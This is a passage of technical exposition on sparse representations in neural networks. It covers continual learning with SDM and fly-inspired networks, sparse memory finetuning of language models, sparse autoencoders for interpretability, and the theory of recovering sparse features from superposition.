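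- A top-k rule keeps only the *k* most excited hidden units active and subtracts the activity of the next one from each. With *k* = 2, activities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0.
- The inputs and each unit's input weights have length 1, so a unit's activity before the top-k rule is its cosine similarity to the input.
- Neither layer has bias terms.
- All weights are positive or zero, to match the cerebellum.

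Under the top-*k* rule, a unit whose random starting weights lie far from all the data never gets into the top *k*, so it never learns. With fewer usable units, each new task overwrites more of what the network learned from earlier tasks. The solution comes from a model of newly formed neurons in the hippocampus. GABA, a chemical that inhibits mature neurons, excites young ones. Bricken and colleagues imitate this "GABA switch" by letting every unit respond at first and then gradually lowering *k* to its final value. This moves the units' weights towards the data before the units have to compete.

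Common training methods can silence the units again. Many of them use momentum, a running average of past gradients (the slopes that training follows). When a unit falls silent, its current gradient is zero but the average is not, so its weights keep moving in an outdated direction. Bricken and colleagues call this stale momentum.

Two popular methods, Adam and RMSProp, also divide each step by a running average of the gradient's size. That average fades while a unit is inactive and recovers slowly. If a gradient of 0.2 then arrives, RMSProp with its usual settings divides it by √(0.01 × 0.2²) = 0.02 and takes a step of 10, compared with a step of 1 for a unit that received the same gradient every time. Bricken and colleagues think these jumps do more harm than the outdated updates, and they used plain gradient descent without momentum for most of their tests.

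### Learning ten classes in five steps

The main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Bricken and colleagues split the classes into five pairs and trained the network on one pair at a time, with 2,000 passes through each to encourage forgetting. The network then had to choose among all ten classes without being told which pair an image came from. A separate, frozen network converted every image to 256 numbers beforehand, and the hidden layer had already been trained on another image collection, ImageNet.

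They compared the SDM network with methods that estimate how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalise changes to the important ones. Of these methods, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is the best known, and Memory Aware Synapses performed best here. They also tested the FlyModel, which is based on the fly's smell circuit and comes from *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021). All the networks in the table had 10,000 hidden units.

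| Method | Accuracy on all ten classes |
|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | 21% |
| EWC | 65% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 67% |
| SDM network (*k* = 10) | 71% |
| FlyModel | 82% |
| SDM network with EWC | 86% |
| Network trained on all classes at once | 93% |

A network that remembers only the last pair can score at most 20%, so the ReLU network forgot almost everything. The SDM network kept much more, and unlike the penalty methods, it did not need information about where one task ended and the next began. Adding EWC helped because top-k limits only which units change, while EWC limits which of those units' weights change.

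The SDM network's lead over the penalty methods is less consistent. With 1,000 units, it scored 63% at *k* = 10 and 70% at *k* = 1, compared with 69% for Memory Aware Synapses. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 units and *k* = 10, it scored 53%, below EWC's 67%. On a longer sequence of 100 classes in 50 steps, it led with 1,000 units, scoring 39% against 24% for Memory Aware Synapses and 12% for EWC.

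The FlyModel's score isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it saw each task's data once and the others saw it 2,000 times.

### Whether sparsity or normalisation does the work

Bricken and colleagues write that every component they took from biology is necessary for continual learning. They tested this by changing one feature at a time in a network with 1,000 units and *k* = 10.

| Change to the SDM network | Accuracy |
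|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Allow negative weights | 57% |
| Train with momentum | 54% |
| Keep the winners' full activity instead of subtracting | 38% |
| Skip the gradual lowering of *k* | 35% |
| Train with Adam | 23% |
| Train with RMSProp | 20% |
| Remove the unit-length rule | 20% |
| Add a bias to the hidden units | 20% |
| Add a bias to the output units | 20% |

The ban on negative weights adds only six points, so "necessary" is too strong a word for it. A network without it still retains most of what the full version does. The output bias is also a special case. During each task, the biases for the current classes grow until the network favours those classes for every image. This looks like forgetting, but the hidden units may still hold information about the earlier classes.

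Sparse activity alone gave little protection against forgetting, and the unit-length result is the most important evidence of this. Without the unit-length rule, the network still activates only ten of its 1,000 units for each image, yet it forgets as badly as a network can. A plain top-k network without the other SDM features scored 29%, only slightly above the dense ReLU network.

A unit's excitation is its cosine similarity to the input multiplied by the length of its weight vector, so a unit of length 3 with a similarity of 0.4 scores 1.2 and beats a unit of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9. Bricken and colleagues found that without normalisation a few such "greedy" units were active for up to half of all images. Although the population was sparse for every input, these units were active so often that every new task overwrote them. A large hidden bias has the same effect.

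The paper also uses entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity spread across the ten classes. If the entropies were computed with natural logarithms, they convert to the following effective numbers of classes per active unit. The SDM network's accuracy is lower than before because this experiment used momentum.

| Network | Classes per active unit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SDM network | 2.7 | 54% |
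| SDM network without subtraction | 3.9 | 35% |
| Plain top-k | 4.4 | 29% |
| SDM network without unit length | 7.1 | 20% |
| Plain ReLU | 9.5 | 21% |

Accuracy is lower in networks whose units respond to more classes, as the overlap formula suggests, but the networks also differ in other ways. For example, 55% of the units in the plain top-k network never responded to anything.

The ablations do not include a dense network with unit-length weights, so they cannot show how much normalisation alone would achieve. The improvement from *k* = 10 to *k* = 1 suggests that sparsity contributes too. The FlyModel gives clearer evidence because its designers removed sparsity and left the rest of the hidden layer unchanged.

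### The fly's version

The FlyModel's hidden units are modeled on the fly's Kenyon cells, and their random input connections never change. Every unit sums the same number of inputs with equal weights, so training cannot make any unit respond to a disproportionate share of examples. To learn an example, the model strengthens only the connections from the active units to the correct class.

Shen and colleagues tested the fly-inspired model on 20 classes of digits and clothing, learned in pairs. By the end, accuracy on each pair had fallen by an average of 7 percentage points since the model first learned it, compared with 27 for EWC. They then tried sparse and dense hidden activity with two learning rules, the fly's and standard training of the output layer. The sparse versions averaged 64% accuracy and the dense ones 7%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. Among the sparse versions,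 accuracy was 75% with the fly's rule and 54% with standard training.

Sparsity therefore made the larger difference, but the learning rule also mattered. Standard rules also weaken the connections to a wrongly chosen class. If two similar classes share active units, training on the second weakens those units' connections to the first, so the units come to support the second class instead. The FlyModel never weakens a connection, so shared units continue to support both classes, and the units they don't share distinguish them.

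Shen and colleagues also proved a condition under which the model can learn perfectly. The proof assumes that each class consists of several distinct prototypes and that any two prototypes have a cosine similarity of at most ξ. For one kind of random connections, two such prototypes share roughly a fraction *f* = *s*^(1−ξ) of their active units, where *s* is the share of all units that are active. The proof works if each class has fewer than 1/*f* prototypes. With ξ = 0.5, the limit is 4 prototypes per class when 5% of units are active and 9 when 1% are, so sparser activity lets a class contain more dissimilar examples.

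### The cost of fixed inputs and few active units

Both models depend on inputs that another network has already processed. The SDM network's accuracy on the five-step CIFAR-10 test was 71% with processed inputs but 42% with raw pixels, on which even a network trained on all the data at once reached only 53%. When Bricken and colleagues trained the image-processing network together with the SDM layer, many units stopped responding, probably because the inputs kept changing after the units had adapted to them. The method therefore doesn't yet show how a deep network could keep learning in all its layers.

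A small *k* also lowers accuracy in ordinary training, without a sequence of tasks. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained network matched a ReLU network only when *k* was at least 250. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few. Xie and colleagues calculated a similar trade-off for the cerebellum.

### Sparse memory layers in language models

A language model can have a much larger sparse layer while the rest of the network stays dense. A memory layer holds a table of trainable keys and values. For each token, it finds the few keys that best match a query and returns a weighted average of their values, as attention does. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which such a table replaced one feed-forward layer. The table had a million slots, and each of its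 four heads read 32 of them per token.

Sparse reading was not enough to prevent forgetting. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that the new text used, the model still lost old abilities, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. These slots resemble the greedy units in the SDM network. The researchers therefore scored each slot by its share of the reads in the current batch, multiplied by

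$$\log\frac{B+1}{b+1}$$

where *B* is the number of batches of general text in a reference set and *b* is the number of those batches that used the slot. With 1,000 reference batches, the second factor is 0 for a slot that all of them used and 6.9 for one that none used. Only the highest-scoring slots change.

In one test, Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating 500 slots per step. They compared this with full finetuning, which changes every weight, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices without changing the original weights. Scores on a separate set of questions fell by 89% after full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning. These drops are relative to a low starting score, which seems to have been about 0.14 out of 1 for the model without a memory layer. The differences are still large, and the sparse method learned at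 least as many of the new facts as the other two.

Lin and colleagues' method caused less forgetting than the others even when all of them used AdamW, a variant of Adam, but it improved further with plain gradient descent. This is consistent with stale momentum, although they did not isolate the cause.

Later tests on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, were less favourable. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports fast learning with little forgetting after some of the model's feed-forward layers were replaced with memory layers, though the best rule for choosing slots depended on the task. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the same four researchers then compared two designs, one in which memory replaces the layers and one in which it is added beside them. The table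 shows their results after training on medical exam questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity on general text | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.1 | 25.6% |
| Added sparse memory | 36.9% | 12.7 | 25.2% |
| Sparse memory in place of the original layers | 35.4% | 16.6 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
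| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |

Added memory prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as with LoRA. Replacing the original layers worked badly for both retention and learning. Lin and colleagues' model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, which may explain why replacement worked for them. Gupta and colleagues caution that they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the extra training that prepared the new layers.

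Protecting a model's original abilities is also different from protecting each new task from the next. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, studied a model with a built-in lookup table indexed by short token sequences. Training only the table on seven tasks in turn changed the model's internal representations of general mathematics text by 26%, compared with 97% for a single LoRA adapter trained throughout. The change did not grow after the first task. But the new tasks interfered with one another as much as they did when training the single adapter, because they rewrote some of the same table rows. Training a fresh LoRA adapter for each task and merging it into the model preserved the new tasks best, although it changed the general representations by 64%.

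Sparse computation also helps when the whole network keeps training, but less. In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) trained language models on books, mathematics, code and German. A dense model forgot 21% more of its original training data than a mixture-of-experts model that learned the new material about equally well. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the researchers froze the part of the sparse model that assigns tokens to experts. Mixing in 25% old data reduced forgetting by about 70% in both models, a much larger effect than the difference between them.

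## How sparse autoencoders recover features from a language model

When one unit serves many purposes, a network forgets easily and is hard to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that this neuron is active reveals little about the text. A sparse autoencoder replaces the polysemantic neurons with a larger set of units, called latents, in the hope that each one responds to a single feature.

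### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for mixed neurons. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions are nearly at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The interference can be small in 512 dimensions, since two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude.

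The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Their vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have a dot product of −0.5. The network stores an input by adding the vectors of the input's active features. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's vector and replaces a negative result with zero.

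| Active features | Sum of their vectors | Dot products with the three vectors | Result after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because all the interference is negative and the clipping removes it. It recovers two equally strong features at half their strength. Three equally strong features cancel out, leaving the same representation as an empty input. If feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 2 has strength 0.4, the network recovers feature 1 at 0.8 and loses feature 2.

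Whether the triangle is worth using depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and is on with probability *p* independently of the others. The network could give two features their own dimensions and always guess *p* for the third, with an average squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages to 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*). This average is smaller than *p*(1 − *p*) when *p* is below one third, and about a twelfth as large when *p* is 5%.

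Elhage and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks represented only the five most important. As features became rarer, the networks packed in more of them, at first as pairs of opposite vectors. Networks without the clipping step never packed in extra features. In other experiments the features formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, though the researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

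Strictly, the features need only be rarely active *together*. If every input contained exactly one of the three features, each could be active a third of the time and the triangle would still recover them all perfectly.

### The autoencoder and its training

Let *x* be the activity of one layer of a language model for one token. The autoencoder computes the activities *f* of its latents, then uses them to rebuild *x*:

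$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step is the encoder and the second the decoder. The columns of *W*_d are the dictionary vectors, one for each latent. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise the average over many tokens of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activity. As in sparse coding, the length of the dictionary vectors needs a limit, so Bricken and colleagues fix it at 1. Other versions replace the penalty with a top-k rule.

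To collect training data, Bricken and colleagues ran a trained language model on 40 million passages and recorded the activity of its 512 feed-forward neurons at 250 tokens in each passage. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of these activation vectors. The language model's weights stayed fixed, and the autoencoder received neither the text nor the model's predictions. Training on more data made the latents easier to interpret.

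Some latents stopped responding to any input, like the dead units in the SDM network. At four points during training, the researchers looked for latents that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps. They reset each one to match an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly, and cleared the optimiser's running averages for its weights.

### One pass instead of a competition

Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, with an absolute-value penalty, has essentially the same objective as a sparse autoencoder, but finds the code differently. In sparse coding, the units compete over many steps for each new input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns one set of encoder weights and applies it to every input in a single pass.

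A single encoder pass can sometimes replace the competition between units. In the earlier example with dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the competition took about 20 steps to silence the wrong unit. An encoder with weight vectors (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) silences it in one pass, because each weight vector is at right angles to the other unit's dictionary vector. Bricken and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trained autoencoders, where latents with nearby dictionary vectors had encoder vectors that pointed further apart, which reduced confusion between the latents.

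Tilting is not enough when features outnumber dimensions. In the three-feature example, sparse coding with a very small penalty recovers two active features at almost full strength, because every other combination of non-negative activities that produces the same input has a higher total activity. No choice of weights and biases lets a ReLU encoder do this for every pair and also give the right activities when only one feature is active.

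Bricken and colleagues accepted the limitation of a single-pass encoder for two reasons. The first was scale, since the autoencoder has to handle billions of vectors. The second was a worry that iterative methods were "too strong" and might extract features that the language model could not use. A feed-forward layer in the language model also gets only one pass, so an autoencoder with a similar structure should be about as good as that layer at separating features.

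Researchers are still studying this trade-off. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a method that narrows the gap between a shared encoder and a separate optimisation for each input. It also notes that a more accurate code does not necessarily consist of the features researchers were looking for.

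### Latents and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues chose a language model with only one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of its 512 neurons. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents most closely and compared its latents with the model's neurons in several ways.

| Measure | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
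| Median human rating, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Accuracy when Claude predicts a unit's effect on the next token (guessing gives 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest counterpart in a second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

For the first row, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated units without knowing which were neurons. The score reflects how confident, consistent and specific an interpretation is, and 0 means Jermyn could not think of one. Many neurons look consistent if you look only at their strongest responses, so Jermyn rated each unit using examples from its whole range of activity. The difference is very large, but it comes from one rater's scores for 162 units.

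For the second row, Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each unit, then used that explanation to judge which tokens the unit would make more likely. Automated scores need careful interpretation because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained and random transformers. In the last row, the second model had the same design and training data as the first but different random starting weights.

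The researchers also replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the language model on it. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that its feed-forward layer normally provides, and 94.5% with one of the largest dictionaries. These figures probably make the autoencoder look better than it is, because models with a small feed-forward layer reached similar percentages in informal tests.

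One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. Arabic script makes up 25% of the tokens that activate it most weakly and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The latent does not respond to some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix that means "the", but another latent does.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether the language model uses this direction in its activity. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and holding the latent at its highest value made the model produce Arabic text. These tests are stronger evidence than the latent's responses alone, because the autoencoder had no information about the model's output during training.

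The Arabic latent's dictionary vector has sizeable weights on at least 27 neurons, and no single neuron represents Arabic. Across the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, Arabic script appeared only once. The neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Languages are good candidates for superposition because a token seldom belongs to two of them at once.

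### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries capture finer distinctions, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents, three did: one mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did.

Some of the finer latents correspond to real differences in what the model predicts. A latent for "the" in mathematical writing makes words such as "denominator" more likely to come next, while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. But one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts, and some of them may be artefacts of the sparsity penalty.

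Suppose the model represents the word "the" and the subject of physics with two perpendicular vectors, each with strength 1. Two separate latents reproduce the sum of these vectors with a total activity of 2. A single latent for "the" in physics text, with a vector halfway between them, reproduces the same sum with an activity of only 1.41. The penalty on total activity therefore favours a latent for each combination of word and subject if the dictionary is large enough, so the size of a dictionary doesn't reliably indicate how many features the model has.

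### Parallel work

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, had tried the method a year earlier in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial data from twice as many features as dimensions, and their autoencoder recovered those features. When the sparsity penalty was too small, the autoencoder reconstructed the data well but found the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error does not prove that the features are correct. The team's first results on a small language model were unclear. Bricken and colleagues, who were still exploring several approaches at the time, credit the team with focusing on sparse autoencoders.

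Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) built on that report in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In the early layers of the smaller model, the latents had far higher automated interpretability scores than individual dimensions or the directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last.

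Researchers edited a language model's activity as it completed sentences about one person giving something to another. To change the name the model gave for the recipient, they had to edit fewer autoencoder latents than principal components. So the latents could help locate the information behind an answer, even when they were hard to describe.

### Scaling up and changing the activation rule

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic released that year. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model.

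| Latents | Share that never responded in 10 million tokens | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The method therefore works on a large model, but it left some of the variance unexplained, and most of the latents in the largest dictionary were useless.

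Many later changes concern the rule that decides which latents are active. The original penalty weakens useful activity as well as unwanted activity, just as it reduced the winning unit's output from 1 to 0.9 in the sparse-coding example. JumpReLU, an alternative described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, gives each latent a threshold and leaves any excitation above it unchanged. The next table applies three rules to latents with excitations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05.

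| Rule | Resulting activities |
|---|---|
| ReLU with a bias of −0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| Top-k with *k* = 1 | 0.9, 0, 0 |

Gated autoencoders use one calculation to choose the active latents and another to set their strengths. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

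The number of active latents can strongly affect how many features an autoencoder recovers, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test in which a top-k autoencoder recovered 98.4% of 128 known features with *k* = 20 but only 23.4% with *k* = 50.

Researchers have also changed what the autoencoder learns. Nested versions train small dictionaries inside larger ones to keep broad features from splitting into narrow ones. Temporal versions account for how features persist or change over a stretch of text. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activity they receive, so their latents describe the computation the layer performs.

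### Why not make the language model sparse?

Bricken and colleagues tested whether training a language model with sparsely active neurons would make those neurons interpretable, which would be simpler than training a separate autoencoder. In some of their models, only one neuron was active at a time, so the layer could not combine features in superposition. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

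They explain the result with a small example. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The last column adds the squared error for comparison.

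| Neuron responds to | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A | B, C or D, equally likely | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | A or B, equally likely | C or D, equally likely | 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy favours a neuron that mixes features over one that represents a single feature, because narrowing down every case a little lowers the loss more than getting one case exactly right and leaving three uncertain. Under squared error, the two solutions have equal loss. A sparse autoencoder trains on squared error, so it lacks this incentive to mix features, but squared error doesn't favour separating them either.

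The example depends on having fewer neurons than features, because mixing features would bring no benefit if each had its own neuron. The 512-neuron model seemed to have many more features than neurons, since the researchers kept finding new features as they enlarged the dictionary. They concluded in 2023 that changes to the architecture could not produce a language model in which every neuron has a single meaning. An earlier attempt, an activation function called SoLU, had made some neurons clearer but apparently made others harder to interpret.

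### Sparse features in a dense code

A network can therefore have sparse activity and still be hard to interpret, and its activity can be dense even when its features are sparse. In the three-feature example, feature 2 alone produces the vector (−0.5, 0.87), so both dimensions are active even though only one feature is. The researcher Neel Nanda repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and found that 92% of the dictionary vectors were spread over more than ten neurons, while only 4% corresponded closely to a single neuron.

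In the residual stream, the share of active units depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating every vector in the stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would leave the model's predictions the same but change how many entries are close to zero. The dictionary vectors would rotate too, so the same few latents would stay active. Templeton and colleagues' figure of fewer than 300 active latents is therefore compatible with a residual stream in which almost every entry is nonzero.

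Sparse autoencoders provide a different kind of evidence from recordings of granule cells or visual cortex, which show how many cells are active in the brain itself. An autoencoder's sparse units belong to a second network, and its designers impose the sparsity. The method relies on each piece of text containing only a few of the many possible features. This fits Bricken's remark that few objects or concepts matter at any moment, but it does not require the language model to have few active neurons. Bricken found that networks trained without noise do not usually become sparse, whereas Li and colleagues found very sparse feed-forward layers in ordinary transformers. Superposition is possible in both cases, as long as the features in a layer seldom interfere with one another.

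## When sparse features can be recovered from mixed activity

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild a layer's activity accurately from the wrong features, as Conjecture's early tests on artificial data showed. Recovering the right ones is possible only if no other set of equally sparse features explains the same activity. Mathematicians have worked out when this holds for a simple model of linear mixing, in which the activity *y* is a weighted sum of feature vectors:

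$$y = \sum_i z_i\, a_i$$

The layer has *M* dimensions and represents *N* features, with *N* larger than *M*. Each vector *aᵢ* has length 1, and at most *k* of the strengths *zᵢ* are nonzero for any input. Since there are more unknown strengths than dimensions, infinitely many sets of strengths produce the same activity, but the limit of *k* nonzero strengths rules out most of them.

### When the dictionary is known

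If the vectors are known and only the strengths are missing, the problem belongs to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns. Let μ be the largest overlap (dot product, ignoring its sign) between any two dictionary vectors. A code with *k* active elements is the sparsest possible, and the only one that sparse, if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

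The proof considers two codes, each with at most *k* active elements, that give the same activity. Their difference has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, and the vectors weighted by those entries sum to zero. The dot product of this sum with the vector that has the largest entry is that entry plus at most 2*k* − 1 other terms, each no larger than μ times the entry. If (2*k* − 1)μ is less than 1, those terms are too small to cancel the entry, so the two codes must be identical.

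For three vectors at 120 degrees, μ is 0.5 and the bound is 1.5, so the formula guarantees recovery of only one active feature. Recovery can fail with two. Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 produce the same activity as feature 3 alone at strength −1, which is a sparser code. Disallowing negative strengths removes the problem, because the only way to change the strengths without changing the activity is to add the same amount to all three.

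The formula is also pessimistic in larger spaces because it depends only on the pair of vectors that overlaps most. Among 4,096 random vectors in 512 dimensions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.23, so the formula guarantees recovery of only two active features. Even if the vectors were arranged to make the largest overlap as small as possible, it could not guarantee recovery of more than 12.

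Compressed sensing gives stronger guarantees when the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse code, so no two such codes produce the same activity. The correct code is then the one with the smallest total activity among those that reproduce the observed activity, and an iterative search can find it. Random dictionaries almost always have this property if *M* is at least *C k* ln(*N*/*k*), where *C* is a constant. In simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovery began to work when *C* was about 2.

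A linear probe is a simpler decoder that estimates each feature by taking the dot product of the activity with one fixed vector, but it needs far more dimensions. Interference from the other active features adds up, so with *k* of them active, each can contribute only about 1/*k* of the tolerated error. Overlaps between random vectors shrink only as 1/√*M*, so *M* has to grow roughly as *k*². Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that no arrangement does much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe hardly helps. The next table applies both scaling rules, without constants.

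| Features | Active at once | Dimensions for iterative decoding, *k* ln(*N*/*k*) | Dimensions for linear decoding, (*k*²/ln *k*) ln(*N*/*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 69 | 300 |
| 1 million | 10 | 115 | 500 |
| 1 million | 100 | 921 | 20,000 |

Multiplying the number of features by 100 requires less than twice as many dimensions, but multiplying the number of active features by ten requires eight times as many for iterative decoding and 40 times as many for linear decoding. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a typical transformer, with 4,096 dimensions, has enough for iterative decoding in the last row but not for linear decoding. This is still true if the constant of 2 raises the requirement for iterative decoding from 921 dimensions to 1,842.

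### When the dictionary is unknown

Nobody knows the true feature vectors of a language model or a brain. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the data can nevertheless determine both the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and scale of the features, a property called identifiability. Order and scale cannot be determined because renumbering the features, or doubling a vector while halving its strengths, leaves the data unchanged.

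The result has a geometric explanation. Inputs that contain features 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that contain features 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes intersect along the direction of feature 1. Any other dictionary that explains every input with two elements must reproduce the same planes, and therefore the same feature directions.

The theorem assumes that features mix linearly and without noise, and that no two codes with at most *k* active elements produce the same activity. It also requires examples of every combination of *k* features. If the strengths of the active features are random, *k* + 1 examples of each combination are enough. That comes to 2,240 examples for 16 features with three active at a time, and about 4 × 10³⁰ for 4,096 features with ten active. The second number is far larger than the 8 billion examples on which Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder.

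In practice, dictionary learning seems to need much less data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a classical method, which searches for each input's code separately, on 100 features with 10 active. The theorem would require about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples, but after 1,000 examples the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.98 with the true ones.

Even when the answer is unique, training may not find it. With 5,000 features, the same method learned vectors whose cosine similarity with the true ones was only about 0.25.

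### Features that always occur together

Features can be recovered only if they appear in varied combinations. Suppose a model has separate features for salt and pepper, but every text that mentions one also mentions the other. If their strengths are always equal, the data contain only the sum of the two vectors, and no method can separate them. If the strengths vary, the data span a plane, but there is no second plane that intersects it along the salt or pepper direction. For example, salt at strength 3 plus pepper at strength 1 is the same as salt at strength 2 plus the sum of both vectors at strength 1. Both descriptions use two elements, and if salt is always stronger, neither needs a negative strength. A penalty on total activity is even lower for the wrong description, just as it is lower for a single latent for "the" in physics text.

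The problem is milder when the dependence runs one way. Every text about spaniels is about dogs, but many texts about dogs do not mention spaniels. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that for any λ of at least zero,

$$z_{\text{dog}}\,a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{sp}}\,a_{\text{sp}} = (z_{\text{dog}} + \lambda z_{\text{sp}})\,a_{\text{dog}} + z_{\text{sp}}\,(a_{\text{sp}} - \lambda a_{\text{dog}})$$

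The data therefore do not determine the direction of the spaniel feature. But in every version of the dictionary, one element is active for all dogs and the other only for spaniels, so someone who interprets each element by looking at which texts activate it would reach the same interpretation.

### Weaker assumptions for sparse autoencoders

Hillar and Sommer assume that the learner knows how many features exist and how many can be active. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders know neither. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identified without knowing their number, if they are sparse and nearly perpendicular. Peng and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, no other dictionary reproduces all the activity with fewer active elements than the true one, and any dictionary with fewer elements in total needs at least twice as many active elements for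 some inputs.

They also proved that a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common features, as long as each is common enough compared with all the features that do not fit. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *i*th most common feature falls as 1/*i*², the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Simulations recovered many more. In autoencoders trained on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the vectors in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. The theory predicts this, but a vector could also recur because training reliably produces the same artefact.

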